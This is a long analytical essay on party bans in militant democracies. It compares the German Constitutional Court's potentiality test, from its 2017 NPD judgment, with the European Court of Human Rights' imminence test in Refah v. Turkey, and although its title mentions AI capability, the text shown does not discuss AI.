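# When may a democracy act against its enemies? Potentiality and imminence tests for party bans, and threats from AI capability

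## Party bans and the problem of timing

A party ban is a binding decision that dissolves a political party and forbids anyone to set up a successor. Several European democracies allow bans to defend against parties that would use elections to end democracy. Courts must judge when a party has become dangerous enough to ban, and two cases show how much the results can differ.

In January 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964, because it was weak. The judges had no doubt that the party wanted to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. But it had fewer than 6,000 members and no seat in the federal parliament or any state parliament. The judges called its success by democratic means entirely impossible, according to the court's press release,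 *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017).

Nineteen years earlier, in January 1998, the Turkish Constitutional Court had dissolved Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party, for activities against the constitutional principle of secularism. Refah was the largest party in parliament, with 158 of 450 seats, and its leader had been prime minister the year before. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the dissolution in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003).

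Together, the two outcomes suggest that a democracy should wait for its enemies to grow strong before it acts, which would be a strange rule because a party is easiest to dissolve while it is small.

Both courts were practising what constitutional lawyers call militant democracy, in which a democracy restricts the political rights of those who would use them to abolish democracy. Croce (2024) notes in *Democracy constrained or militant* that scholars generally trace the model to two articles published in 1937 by Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist in exile in the United States. Loewenstein had in mind the fall of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended with Hitler's appointment as chancellor in 1933. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) described fascism as a technique for taking power by exploiting democratic rights, and concluded that the Republic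 had "foundered on its own concepts of constitutional legality".

He saw the objection that a democracy stands for free speech and fair play for all opinions, and so cannot curtail them without destroying its own justification. He answered with an analogy to war, when democracies had temporarily suspended constitutional principles and few people had seriously objected. The analogy still depends on timing, because it only helps if the state can tell when the war has started.

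### What a ban does and who decides

After 1945, West Germany wrote militant democracy into Article 21 of its constitution, the Basic Law. The article's first paragraph lets anyone found a party and gives parties a part in forming the political will of the people. The second paragraph makes an exception for parties whose aims or whose adherents' behaviour show that they "seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order" (English text from the Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's federal returning officer). The exception also covers parties that work to put the survival of the state at risk.

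The free democratic basic order is much narrower than the constitution as a whole. It consists of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The Federal Constitutional Court's full NPD ruling, *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), left out federalism and a republican form of government, because a centralised state or a constitutional monarchy can also be a free democracy. A German party may therefore campaign for a constitutional monarchy without risking a ban for doing so.

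If the court finds a party unconstitutional, it must dissolve the party. Article 21(2) provides no lighter sanction, and the judges read it as leaving no room for a separate proportionality test. The court also prohibits substitute organisations and may confiscate the party's property. The party's members of parliament can lose their seats as an indirect consequence. Under similar rules in Turkey, Refah's assets passed automatically to the Treasury, and the Turkish court barred six of its leaders from party politics for five years.

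Successor parties are prohibited because parties are easy to refound. Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, a survey of anti-fascist laws across Europe, called the outlawing of subversive movements the most comprehensive and effective measure available, and then listed outlawed parties that had come back under new names. Czechoslovakia had the strictest law, a 1933 statute that made it unlawful to refound a dissolved party, stripped members of their seats and allowed the state to take the party's property. In 1935 Konrad Henlein's Sudeten German party, which Loewenstein regarded as the old National Socialists reborn, won 44 seats, one fewer than the leading Czech government party. Writing a year before Germany annexed the Sudetenland, Loewenstein still thought the law had worked, since Henlein's party kept to the parliamentary rules and did not become a private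 army.

In Germany, the Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the federal government can each apply for a party ban. A state government can also apply if the party is active only in that state. None of them is obliged to apply. Only the Constitutional Court can decide on a ban, a rule that lawyers call the party privilege. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Banning political parties*, the rule exists because majority parties could otherwise get rid of unwanted competitors. Until the court has ruled, no authority may act against the party's existence, however hostile to the constitution its conduct is.

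The Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings Concerning the Prohibition of Political Parties* describes a two-stage procedure. The judges first assess on the written record whether the application has prospects of success. If it does, they hold main proceedings, and any decision against the party then needs the votes of two thirds of the members of the responsible Senate. A Senate has eight judges, so a ban takes six votes.

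The court has banned only two parties, the Socialist Reich Party, a Nazi successor organisation, in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956. A first attempt to ban the NPD failed in 2003, before the judges reached the merits, because the state had kept informants inside the party's leadership during the proceedings. On 2 December 2026 Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reported that several Social Democratic state interior ministers want to examine applying for a ban on the Alternative for Germany (AfD), whose candidate could become the party's first head of a state government.

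The Strasbourg court decides whether a state that has banned a party violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It cannot ban a party itself. The dissolved party and its leaders can each bring a complaint. Moe (2003), in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, a legal commentary on the case, explains that seven judges hear the complaint, an important case can go on to a Grand Chamber of seventeen, and the final judgment binds the state.

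The Convention has no article on political parties, so the judges apply Article 11, on freedom of assembly and association. The European Court of Human Rights' *Political parties and associations* (2022) confirms that this article covers parties. The judges first establish that the state interfered with the freedom. They then ask, in order, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served one of the aims that Article 11 lists, such as national security or the rights of others, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the sanction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it. In party cases, most of the argument is about necessity.

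Article 11 also covers groups whose views "offend, shock or disturb", a phrase that recurs in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 11 of the Convention*. States may still act against associations that pursue goals contrary to pluralist democracy, but the protection has had some force in practice. By Moe's count, Refah was the fifteenth party that Turkish authorities had dissolved in recent times. The Court had examined three of the earlier dissolutions and found a violation in each.

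### Two ways to get the timing wrong

A state acts too early if it restricts a group that would never have been able to do the feared harm, and too late if the restriction can no longer prevent that harm.

Acting too early harms more than the party's own freedom. The European Court of Human Rights observed in *Refah* that parties are the only associations that can come to power, so a measure against one affects democracy in the whole country. The mistake is also hard to discover afterwards, because nobody can observe what a dissolved party would have done. Emergency defences can also damage democracy themselves. Loewenstein counted Estonia among the successes of militant democracy, although he described its president as having held almost unlimited power under a one-party system since 1934. He expected this arrangement to be transitional.

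When a state acts too late, part of the problem is that its means of acting no longer work. Loewenstein wrote that counteraction by a threatened state "usually comes too late and is paralyzed by fear of civil war". He also noted that after the German elections of September 1930, any constitutional amendment against the extremist parties needed those parties' votes. Germany's current ban procedure has a similar weakness, because a party that wins a majority in the Bundestag and forms the federal government controls two of the three bodies that can apply for a ban.

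Each error could be avoided easily enough if the other did not exist. A state that never banned anyone would never act too early, and one that banned every party with suspicious aims would seldom act too late. What makes the choice hard is that the best evidence of danger arrives together with the obstacles to acting on it. Refah's results show the pattern:

| Date | Refah's share |
|---|---|
| Local elections, March 1989 | about 10% |
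| General election, 1991 | 16.88% |
| General election, December 1995 | about 22% |
| Local elections, November 1996 | about 35% |
| Opinion poll, January 1997 | 38% |

Local and general elections are not strictly comparable, but Refah's support was clearly rising, and according to another prediction from the 1997 poll, it might reach 67% at the election due about four years later. In 1989 a prosecutor could have shown little more than speeches and a tenth of the local vote. By 1997 the evidence that Refah might soon govern alone was much stronger. The party also claimed four million members by then, and dissolving it meant removing the first choice of more than a fifth of the electorate.

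A ban is also less likely to work once a party has grown. A large party has more local organisers who can rebuild it under another name and more sympathisers among the officials who would have to enforce the ruling. Loewenstein's survey from the 1930s supports this, though it is only one observer's impression. He reported that countries that delayed their laws found it increasingly difficult to suppress established movements.

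The window for action is the period in which there is enough evidence to justify a ban and the ban would still work. It runs from *E*, the date on which the evidence first suffices, to *L*, the last date on which a ban would still prevent the harm. If *E* falls after *L*, there is no window, because by the time the state has enough evidence, a ban can no longer prevent the harm. A stricter standard of proof moves *E* later without changing *L*. A looser standard moves *E* earlier, but the state will then dissolve more parties that would have stayed small.

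Neither the Federal Constitutional Court nor the European Court of Human Rights requires a state to wait for certainty. The Federal Constitutional Court held that waiting until the overthrow of the constitutional order is probable would defeat the purpose of the party-ban rule, which was a response to the Nazi party's rise. The European Court held that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its programme. These rulings establish only that a state may act before those points. How much earlier it may act depends on what it has to prove.

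### What a test has to ask

A party's growth is evidence of what it could do, but it isn't evidence that the party wants to abolish democracy, since harmless parties also grow. Any legal test therefore has to assess separately what the party wants, what it does, and whether it could succeed.

The evidence of a party's aims is mostly what its members say and write. German judges look at leaders' speeches, training material and the party press as well as the programme, because the party's real aim matters more than the one it professes. For the same reason, Strasbourg judges compare the programme with what the leaders do and say.

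A ban also requires conduct, because a democracy does not ban opinions. The German term is *darauf ausgehen*, officially translated as "seeking", and it means that the party must work actively and systematically against the free democratic basic order, not merely reject it. This work need not be criminal. The usual difficulty is deciding whether the acts of particular members count as acts of the party. The European Court of Human Rights also requires acts and speeches to be imputable to the party as a whole.

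Judging whether a party could succeed means predicting how other people will act as well as what the party will do. In the NPD case, the prediction depended partly on how Germans were likely to vote and partly on the refusal of the other parties in the federal and state parliaments to form coalitions with the NPD. The party's own papers could not have settled either point.

The tests for banning a party differ mainly in how they treat its prospects of success. The German court now requires potentiality, meaning specific and weighty indications that the party's actions could succeed. The Strasbourg court requires imminence, meaning a danger to democracy that is sufficiently established and near. In 1956 the German court held that it could ban the Communist Party even if the party had no chance of reaching its goals in the foreseeable future. It expressly abandoned that rule in 2017, in its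 judgment on the NPD. Under the 1956 rule, the NPD's weakness would not have prevented a ban, because the party had unconstitutional aims and was working systematically towards them.

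## The German test: could the party possibly succeed?

The rule that German judges gave up in 2017 came from a case about a party in decline. In November 1951 the federal government applied for a ban on the Communist Party of Germany (KPD). According to the Bundestag's research service, the government's reasons included the party's call for a revolution against Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government, its close ties to communist East Germany, and a public poll on rearmament that it held although the authorities had declared the poll illegal.

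The judges took almost five years to decide. Meanwhile the KPD's vote collapsed, and Molier and Rijpkema (2018) report in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* that this raised doubts about whether the country still needed a ban. When court proceedings began, three years after the application, the party had no seats left in the federal parliament (Deutschlandmuseum, *Communists banned!*). By the judgment in August 1956, it had deputies only in the state parliaments of Bremen and Lower Saxony (Federal Constitutional Court, *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Verbot der KPD*, 1956).

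The judges banned the party anyway, because the legal standard they applied did not depend on its chances of success. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, translates that standard as an "actively combative and aggressive attitude" towards the free democratic basic order. A party could discuss other forms of government without risking a ban, but the court could dissolve it once it had a political programme permanently aimed at fighting the basic order.

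Under this standard, judges had to establish what a party wanted and whether it was working toward that goal, but they did not have to forecast elections. They could therefore ban a party long before it became dangerous, or even if it never would. In the KPD's case, the court did not have to decide which kind of party it was dealing with.

### Why the court began to look at prospects

In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court kept most of the 1956 standard but changed the meaning of one word, "seeking". The *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) call a party ban the sharpest weapon a democratic state has against an organised enemy, "albeit a double-edged one". A ban restricts the same political freedom it is supposed to protect. The court concluded that Article 21(2) is an exception to the freedom of parties and that it had to read each condition narrowly.

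The judges then considered the article's purpose, which is preventive. If a party is entirely unlikely to get any closer to its aims, a ban has nothing to prevent. They therefore held that such a party is not "seeking" to abolish the basic order within the meaning of the article, even if it wants to.

This is a rather strained reading of the word. People can seek things they have no chance of getting, and the 1956 court assumed that parties can too. The article's purpose supports the new reading better. A ban is supposed to protect democracy, and dissolving a party that cannot harm democracy does not protect it.

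Molier and Rijpkema suggest a further explanation, that German democracy had matured. In the 1950s West Germany's only democratic tradition was the short and traumatic one of the Weimar Republic, so strict policing of the limits of politics was easier to understand. A more stable democracy can allow more freedom. They also see the influence of the Strasbourg court, which had long considered the risk to democracy in its own review.

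### Aims, and work towards them

The court still begins with the party's aims, which must be to abolish or undermine the free democratic basic order. A party aims to abolish the order if it wants to remove any of its three elements or replace the whole with a different system. "Undermining" is a lower bar, which a party meets once its political concept noticeably threatens the order. A party that attacks the rule of law cannot defend itself by professing loyalty to democracy, because the judges regard the elements as interlocking.

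Some radical aims remain permissible. A party may seek to replace parliament with referendums, since the people would still rule, but disparaging parliament in order to set up a one-party state is incompatible with the basic order. The judges treated a resemblance to National Socialism as evidence of a party's aims, but not as a sufficient ground for a ban.

The court also needs rules about whose words and acts count as the party's. Those of the executive committee, leading functionaries and party newspapers count automatically. Those of an ordinary member count only if they had a political context and the party approved or condoned them. Those of supporters who are not members generally count only if the party influenced or endorsed them. Crimes need a specific link to the party, such as practical help or the involvement of its members. It is not enough that the party stirred up hostility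 and somebody else then committed an offence in that climate.

Once the party's aims are clear, the judges examine what it does to achieve them. They require systematic action that amounts to "qualified preparation" for abolishing or undermining the basic order. The action is systematic if the party works continually towards its political concept and if individual acts express a basic tendency of the party. It is qualified preparation if the party's activities are purposefully connected to ending the basic order. Legal activities such as training courses, election campaigns and street rallies can be part of it.

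### Indications that the party could succeed

The remaining condition is potentiality, which requires specific and weighty indications that the party could succeed. This means, the judges said, that the court may not ban a party whose success appears entirely unlikely. To meet the condition, a party must have sufficient means of influence and actually use them. On this wording, a wealthy party with an idle organisation would not meet it.

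The Bundesrat, which had brought the case against the NPD, argued for a weaker test. A party would meet it if the party designed its statements to be put into practice and they could lead to action. The judges answered that this is true of everything any party says. They wanted evidence that the call to action might work.

The court makes an overall assessment of whether the party could succeed. It looks at the condition of the party itself: how many members it has and whether the number is rising or falling, how well it is organised, how much money it has, and how well it can mobilise people and run campaigns. It looks at the party's effect on society through election results, publications, alliances and networks of supporters. It also considers which public offices and seats the party holds and what methods and strategies it uses. Any other fact that bears on the party's chances can count,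 and the judges gave no factor a fixed weight.

The court can ban a party that has not created a concrete danger, meaning a situation in which harm is likely soon if nobody acts, because Article 21(2) is meant to stop such dangers from arising. The judges also gave a practical reason, in a passage Molier and Rijpkema quote from the German text. If the state had to wait for a concrete danger, the party might by then be so strong that nobody could enforce the ban.

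The party also does not have to break the criminal law to be banned. The NPD argued that a ban is legitimate only against violent subversive movements, but the judges rejected this.

Most other areas of German constitutional law require a proportionality test to determine whether a measure goes too far. Theil explains that party bans have no such test because the constitutional article requires the court to declare a party unconstitutional if the conditions are met, which leaves the judges no discretion for the test to guide. He finds this somewhat at odds with the Strasbourg case law, although the German judges insisted that the two are compatible.

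The potentiality requirement matters more because the German court does not apply a proportionality check. A court that could weigh the harm of a ban against its benefits might spare a tiny party because banning it would do more harm than good. The German court cannot do this, so the requirement that success be possible protects the tiny party instead.

### Force and an atmosphere of fear

The judges took into account that a party with no hope of winning elections might still get its way by other means. As a rule, a party that pursues its unconstitutional aims through force or crime meets the condition of "seeking". The use of force is itself a weighty indication that the party could succeed. Theil reads the judgment as holding that violence or crime would always be enough, but the court's English text uses the more cautious "as a rule".

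A party succeeds if it undermines the basic order, which it can do without taking power. That order includes every citizen's equal chance to take part in politics, and a party that beats up its opponents has already taken that chance away from some of them. Violence therefore matters to the test, even though a few violent people are no more likely to overthrow the German state than a few peaceful ones.

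The same reasoning applies to intimidation that breaks no criminal law. A party can show its potential by creating an "atmosphere of fear" that is likely, in the long term, to undermine free and equal participation in politics, even if only in a limited region. If people in one rural district no longer dare to stand for the council or attend a meeting about a home for refugees, democracy there has been damaged, whatever the party's share of the national vote.

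However, the party's conduct must be objectively likely to restrict political freedom, and the court does not accept purely subjective feelings of threat as proof. The rules on whose acts count as the party's also apply here, so the court must trace the intimidation to the party itself.

### How the judges assessed the NPD

The NPD met the conditions on aims and on systematic work. It followed what it called a four-pillar strategy of fighting for hearts and minds, the street, the parliaments, and the "organised will", by which it meant a broad nationalist movement under its own leadership. In 2015 it held 192 events with more than 20 participants each, and about 23,000 people attended them in total. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted all this as qualified preparation but found no evidence that the work might succeed.

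The party had won 1.3% of the vote in the federal election of 2013. In 2014 it took a single seat in the European Parliament with 1.0%, which was possible only because Germany no longer applied a minimum threshold in European elections. In the western states its latest results ranged from 0.2% in Bremen to 1.2% in Saarland. It had done much better in two eastern states, but there its vote was falling:

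| State parliament | 2004–2006 | 2009–2011 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony | 9.2% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania | 7.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

With the results in the last column, the NPD lost its remaining seats in state parliaments. It could not make up for this through allies, because the other parties would not form a coalition with it or even cooperate with it occasionally.

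The NPD held 367 of the more than 200,000 municipal seats in Germany, or less than 0.2%. The Bundesrat pointed to places where the party had won as much as 27.2% of the vote in 2014. Most of these had only a few hundred or a few thousand inhabitants, and in the surrounding districts the party never got more than 7%. The judges concluded that the party could not shape policy anywhere, even where it was strongest.

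Its prospects outside elections looked no better. Membership had peaked at 28,000 in 1969, more than four times its level when the court ruled. The party chairman told the court that the party had grown by 8% over the previous year, but this did not change the judges' view of the long-term trend. An expert witness described the NPD as isolated and ostracised. Its former chairman, Holger Apfel, testified that the public had always thought the party more important than it was, and that it had staged scandals in parliament to appear effective.

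The most telling evidence came from protests against asylum seekers and Islam, where the NPD often worked through groups that looked neutral. Attendance at the rallies of one such group, MVGIDA, fell from about 600 to 120 once people could see that the NPD dominated it. In the Saxon town of Schneeberg, more than 1,500 people attended the first three torchlit marches against a home for asylum seekers, but only about 250 came to the fourth, in January 2014, when the NPD appeared more openly as an organiser. The party could evidently draw on popular anger about asylum, but people stayed away when they saw that it was behind a protest. The judges found no sign that the party's social acceptance was growing.

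The only remaining route was through force and fear. The Bundesrat first claimed that the NPD had created "national liberated zones", areas that the far right controlled, but later conceded that there were none. The judges accepted that right-wing extremists were the majority in Jamel, a tiny village in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, and that the village's appearance showed it. But they treated Jamel as a special case involving a few people, and relied on an expert who said that the situation could not be transferred to larger villages or towns.

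Evidence from two larger places supported this view. In Anklam, which the Bundesrat had presented as an area of far-right dominance, the NPD had 2 of the 25 council seats. In Lübtheen, where several leading NPD functionaries lived, it had 2 of 17. Both towns also had active citizens' groups that opposed the party.

As evidence of violence, the Bundesrat cited 1,031 offences against asylum homes in 2015, 177 of them violent. The judges would not attribute these to the NPD, even though its agitation had helped create a hostile climate. They were also not persuaded by a list of 57 convictions of party functionaries. The list covered 25 years, and most of the political offences on it concerned propaganda. The remaining evidence was about 20 violent incidents in more than ten years, mostly scuffles around political events. The judges held that these did not "(yet)" show a general tendency of the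 party to use force.

The judges were stricter in their findings on fear than the definition might suggest. In Tröglitz, a small town in Saxony-Anhalt, the mayor had resigned after an NPD district councillor announced a demonstration that would pass his house. The judges accepted that he may have felt threatened, but held that a march along an approved route did not in itself interfere with free participation in politics. In Schneeberg, 30 to 50 people with burning torches had gathered outside the mayor's home after a demonstration. The judges found no indication that the NPD had instigated or supported the gathering.

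An elected official's resignation after an extremist announces a march past his home looks very much like the harm the Federal Constitutional Court had described. The case failed because the judges looked for an objective restriction of freedom and a pattern across the whole party. The court said that the police and the criminal courts must deal with such intimidation. A party could therefore be banned for creating fear, but a state seeking a ban on that ground would need much better evidence than the Bundesrat had.

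The judges were unanimous. They also refused to make the state pay the NPD's legal costs, since the party had avoided a ban only because it lacked potentiality.

### Anti-constitutional but legal

The party therefore remained legal, even though the country's highest court had just described it as an enemy of the constitution. Molier and Rijpkema explain that German law now distinguishes between anti-constitutional (*verfassungsfeindlich*) and unconstitutional (*verfassungswidrig*) parties. An anti-constitutional party fights the basic order but has no potential to harm it. It keeps the full party privilege, so a town may not refuse it the use of a municipal hall, for example. At the time it also kept its state funding. Theil reports that other commentators say this in-between category creates uncertainty and new problems.

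Andreas Voßkuhle, the court's president, acknowledged that some people might find the outcome irritating. *Streitbare oder naive Demokratie?* quotes his answer that a party ban is not about policing convictions or world views. He also mentioned other possible responses, such as withdrawing state funding.

Whether this answer is good enough depends on what one thinks a ban is for. If a ban is a penalty for hostility to democracy, the NPD deserved one as much as a more popular party would have. The German court regards a ban as a preventive measure, so it can consistently condemn a party's aims and leave the party alone, just as the police may know that someone holds violent opinions and still have no grounds for an arrest.

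### Does the test make the state wait too long?

The strongest objection to potentiality is that a ban may come too late. Under the 1956 standard, the state could act against a hostile party as soon as it had evidence of the party's aims and activities. Now it must let the party grow until success is possible, and by then a ban is harder to carry out. The court had rejected the concrete-danger standard for much the same reason. The argument applies to potentiality too, though less strongly, because a party's success becomes possible before harm becomes likely.

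Molier and Rijpkema illustrate the dilemma with a hypothetical case between the extremes, an anti-democratic party with 15 of 100 seats in parliament and no real prospect of joining a government. If judges consider only the risk to democracy, they might decide to wait and see. But if they consider the side effects of a ban, they might find that it is already too late, because the party's large following might actively resist. The German test includes the risk to democracy but not the side effects of a ban, so it gives judges no reason to act before a ban becomes harder.

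The length of the proceedings makes this worse. In December 2012 the Bundesrat decided to apply for a ban on the NPD. It filed the application a year later, and the court ruled in January 2017. The NPD still had seats in the parliaments of Saxony and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania when the application was filed, but it lost them before the ruling. The KPD also shrank while its case was pending, but in 1956 this did not matter. Applicants today have to predict how strong a party will be several years later. They may lose if they apply when it is weak, but if they wait until it is strong, it may keep growing while the court deliberates.

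Defenders of the judgment can reply that the threshold is low, since success need only be possible, not probable. A party usually needs several elections to grow from 1% to a serious share of the vote, which gives the state some warning. The court also rejected the application only on the facts as they then stood, and its repeated use of "currently" and "yet" suggests that the answer could change. Meanwhile, the state can prosecute crimes and protect people from threats without banning the party.

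Theil defends the judgment more generally, as an expression of faith in German democracy, which he considers resilient enough to tolerate a radical minority and fight it mainly by political argument. This is convincing for the NPD, which had been losing that argument for years, but less helpful for a party that is winning it, because his confidence depends on the radicals remaining a minority.

### How much is "possible"?

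The other main difficulty is that the threshold is vague. Molier and Rijpkema ask how many seats in parliament would be enough for a ban. They also ask how the court should treat a party with many seats that every other party refuses to work with, or one with hardly any seats but a strong influence on society through agitation. The judges listed the factors a future court should consider but did not explain how to weigh them against each other.

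In 2007 the NPD had 7,014 members, more than twice as many as in 1996, and seats in two state parliaments. These gains made its success more plausible, but it was still far from power and had no coalition partner. The 2017 judgment does not settle whether the party could have succeeded in 2007, because by 2017 almost every factor suggested that it could not.

The judges also named no period of time, referring only to the foreseeable future when they assessed the NPD. Much more is possible in politics over thirty years than over two, so a judge who looks further ahead will find more parties dangerous, even if everyone agrees about the facts.

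Thorsten Kingreen, a German constitutional lawyer, doubts that the threshold is coherent. He asks what sort of danger the court means if a party need not pose a concrete one. He thinks that judges who require specific and weighty evidence about a particular party and its behaviour are in effect requiring a concrete danger. Molier and Rijpkema disagree, because evidence can be specific without showing that harm is likely. Detailed membership lists and accounts might prove only that a party has a small chance of success. Their reading fits the judgment better, since the judges expressly rejected a requirement that success be probable. But it permits a ban across a very wide range of chances, from just above "entirely unlikely" to just below "probable".

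Molier and Rijpkema accept the vagueness because parties have more protection than they had in the 1950s, and because no formula could give the mathematically correct moment for a ban. This is fair as a comparison with the old rule, but less reassuring to a party that wants to know where it stands or a government that has to decide whether to apply for a ban.

Courts usually make vague standards more precise by applying them to many different cases. Sophie Schoenberger, a law professor, observes that the law on party bans lacks these repeated rulings. Because the standards changed so much after the early bans, she thinks a forecast of how the court would decide today can be based essentially on its two recent decisions about one small party, the NPD, which now calls itself Die Heimat.

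Some liberal critics think the bar is still too low. The title of Meier, Leggewie and Lichdi's (2017) chapter on the judgment translates as "'High hurdles' look different". In *Wie weiter mit dem Parteiverbot*, Meier describes the party ban as a problem that many people in Germany mistake for a solution, and argues that no system is better than democracy at integrating its enemies. His main example is Joschka Fischer, a street militant of the 1970s who later became foreign minister. Fischer's career shows that a democracy can win over an individual radical, but he gave up street fighting on his way into office. Supporters of a ban worry about parties that could gain power without giving up their aims.

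## The Strasbourg test: is the danger sufficiently imminent?

Refah was already in government when, on 21 May 1997, Turkey's chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve it. The party had come first in the 1995 general election and formed a coalition with the centre-right True Path Party in June 1996, with its chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, as prime minister. A poll in January 1997 suggested that Refah might win the next general election outright. It left office in July 1997, and the Constitutional Court dissolved it on 16 January 1998.

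The prosecutor relied on what Refah's leading members had said and done, because the party's constitution and programme contained nothing against secularism. In two speeches in 1993, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes at length, Erbakan proposed that citizens should be able to choose a legal system that suited their beliefs. In April 1994 he told Refah's MPs that the party would certainly establish a "just order", and that the country had to decide whether the change would be peaceful or violent. In May 1997 one of those MPs said that he would fight to the end for sharia, and that blood would flow if anyone tried to close the religious colleges. Other evidence was weaker. Erbakan had received the heads of Islamic movements at his official residence during Ramadan, and the justice minister had visited a party colleague in prison awaiting trial for incitement.

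The law changed during the case. By statute, a party counted as a centre of anti-constitutional activity only if it had refused to expel members with criminal convictions. Parliament had abolished the relevant offence, anti-secular propaganda, in 1991, so prosecutors could no longer obtain such convictions. The Constitutional Court struck out the condition a week before it dissolved Refah. The party complained that it could not have known which rules would apply. The Strasbourg judges disagreed, because the constitution itself allowed the dissolution and Refah's leaders, two of them lawyers, had taken part in parliamentary debates on the relevant articles.

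### Two judgments in Strasbourg

Refah and three of its leaders complained to Strasbourg in May 1998. On 31 July 2001 a Chamber found no violation of the Convention, by four votes to three. On 13 February 2003 the Grand Chamber reached the same result unanimously. By then former members of Refah had founded a new party, the AKP, and won a general election.

None of the three dissenters sat in the Grand Chamber, so its unanimous vote does not mean that they had changed their minds. Two of the four judges from the Chamber majority did sit, but the other fifteen judges were new to the case, and all of them agreed with that majority.

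The applicants attributed the ban to big business and the military, which they said wanted to be rid of Refah because its economic policy threatened their interests. Neither the majority nor the dissenters found enough evidence for this. They disagreed only about whether the ban was necessary in a democratic society.

### How the Grand Chamber reasoned

The Grand Chamber said that a party may campaign to change the law and even the constitutional structure of the state, as long as it uses legal and democratic means and the change is compatible with fundamental democratic principles. A party that incites violence, or whose policy aims to destroy democracy, cannot use the Convention to escape penalties for doing so. Being inspired by religious values does not by itself make a party an enemy of democracy.

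Two of the judges, Ress and Rozakis, thought this passage was too sweeping. They wrote in a separate opinion that a party does not lose its protection just because some members break the law at a demonstration, and that a campaign to change a particular right is not an attack on democracy as such.

The judges said that only convincing and compelling reasons can justify a party ban, and that states have a limited "margin of appreciation", or room for their own judgment. But the Grand Chamber gave states more latitude on timing, accepting that national authorities are better placed than an international court to decide when to intervene.

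The judges recalled that totalitarian movements in Europe had prospered under democracy before doing away with it. A state therefore need not wait for a party to take power before acting, provided that the danger is sufficiently established and imminent and the national courts have examined it in detail. The Grand Chamber added that states have a duty to protect people's rights against private bodies as well as officials, and that a power to act preventively is consistent with this duty. A state that waits may fail the people whose rights are at risk. But the judges said only that a state may be justified in acting, and did not require a ban.

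To decide whether a ban meets a pressing social need, the Court looks at three points:

- whether there is plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent;
- whether the acts and speeches of leaders and members are attributable to the whole party;
- whether those acts and speeches add up to a clear picture of a society that is incompatible with democracy.

The judges also take the country's history into account. The wording on imminence is easy to misread. The state must first prove that a risk exists, and plausible evidence is enough only to show how near it is.

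The Grand Chamber dealt with timing before it turned to Refah's aims. It concluded from the election results and the poll that Refah had "the real potential to seize political power" without the compromises of a coalition. Governing alone would have let the party carry out an undemocratic programme, if it had one.

Refah objected that the Turkish court had punished it for old speeches. The judges answered that the risk from a party can grow over the years, because its policy becomes clearer as the speeches accumulate and its chances of power may improve. A speech that mattered little in 1993, when Refah had won 17% in the last general election, could therefore matter more by 1998. That is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent harm, but it means a party cannot know, when one of its leaders speaks, how much the speech will count against it later.

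The judges would not criticise the Turkish authorities either for failing to act earlier, when the danger might not yet have been real, or for not waiting until Refah was tabling bills in parliament. The chosen date fell within Turkey's margin of appreciation. In terms of the window for action, they found that January 1998 lay between *E* and *L* but did not fix either date, so the judgment does little to show whether Turkey could have banned Refah in 1995 or could safely have waited until 1999.

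### Whose words, and what they added up to

The judges attributed Erbakan's words to the party because he was its chairman and had never said he was speaking only for himself. They treated the two vice-chairmen the same way. They also attributed to Refah what its members of parliament and one of its mayors had said, because they had been elected on a Refah platform. The party had put several of them forward for important offices after their speeches, and had sent one of the speeches to its local branches as training material. It expelled three members of parliament, but only after the prosecutor had applied for a ban, and the judges regarded the expulsions as an attempt to avoid dissolution.

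The Court found two parts of the model of society Refah advocated incompatible with the Convention. The first was a plurality of legal systems, which would discriminate between citizens by making their rights depend on their religion, and would end the state's role as the neutral guarantor of everyone's rights. The second was sharia, which the Court described as fixed and therefore closed to pluralism and to the development of public freedoms. Refah replied that it could hardly have wanted both, since a single religious law and a choice of laws exclude each other. The judges pointed to the Ottoman Empire, where sharia had governed Muslims while other communities kept their own rules.

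The judges also took the risk seriously partly because Turkey had been a theocracy under the Ottomans and religious fundamentalists had taken power in other states. In their view, each state may oppose such movements in the light of its own experience. Judge Kovler agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had treated both sharia and legal pluralism too crudely. He pointed out that some constitutional systems give members of minorities their own personal status.

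The evidence on violence was ambiguous, and the judges used the ambiguity against Refah. Nobody disputed that the party had so far pursued its aims by legitimate means. But several of its members had mentioned possibly using force, and its leaders had not promptly distanced themselves from those remarks. The Grand Chamber concluded that Refah did not rule out force to carry out its plans or keep its system in place.

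Finally, the judges asked whether the ban was proportionate and found that its effects were limited. Only five members of parliament lost their seats, and the other 152 continued their careers. The party's assets were worth little, and the restrictions on its leaders were temporary.

### What was imminent

In ordinary English, "imminent" means about to happen. Refah's lawyers had something like this in mind when they told the Turkish court that the ban failed the US Supreme Court's "clear and present danger" test. There was no coup plan and no bill to introduce sharia.

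In Strasbourg law, a danger can be imminent even if it is several years away. When Refah was dissolved, the next general election was due in about three years, and the danger was that the party would win it outright. Its opportunity to take power was near, but the harm would have come later, after it had formed a government and passed its laws.

In its 2001 Chamber judgment, the European Court of Human Rights said that the statements on headscarves, the Ramadan reception and the prison visit did not, taken separately, pose an imminent threat to the secular state. It found that the danger was "more tangible and more immediate" because Refah had a real chance of carrying out its plans. The judges described those plans as achievable because of the party's influence and because similar movements had succeeded elsewhere. Refah's election results showed how soon it might achieve the aims evident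 in its conduct.

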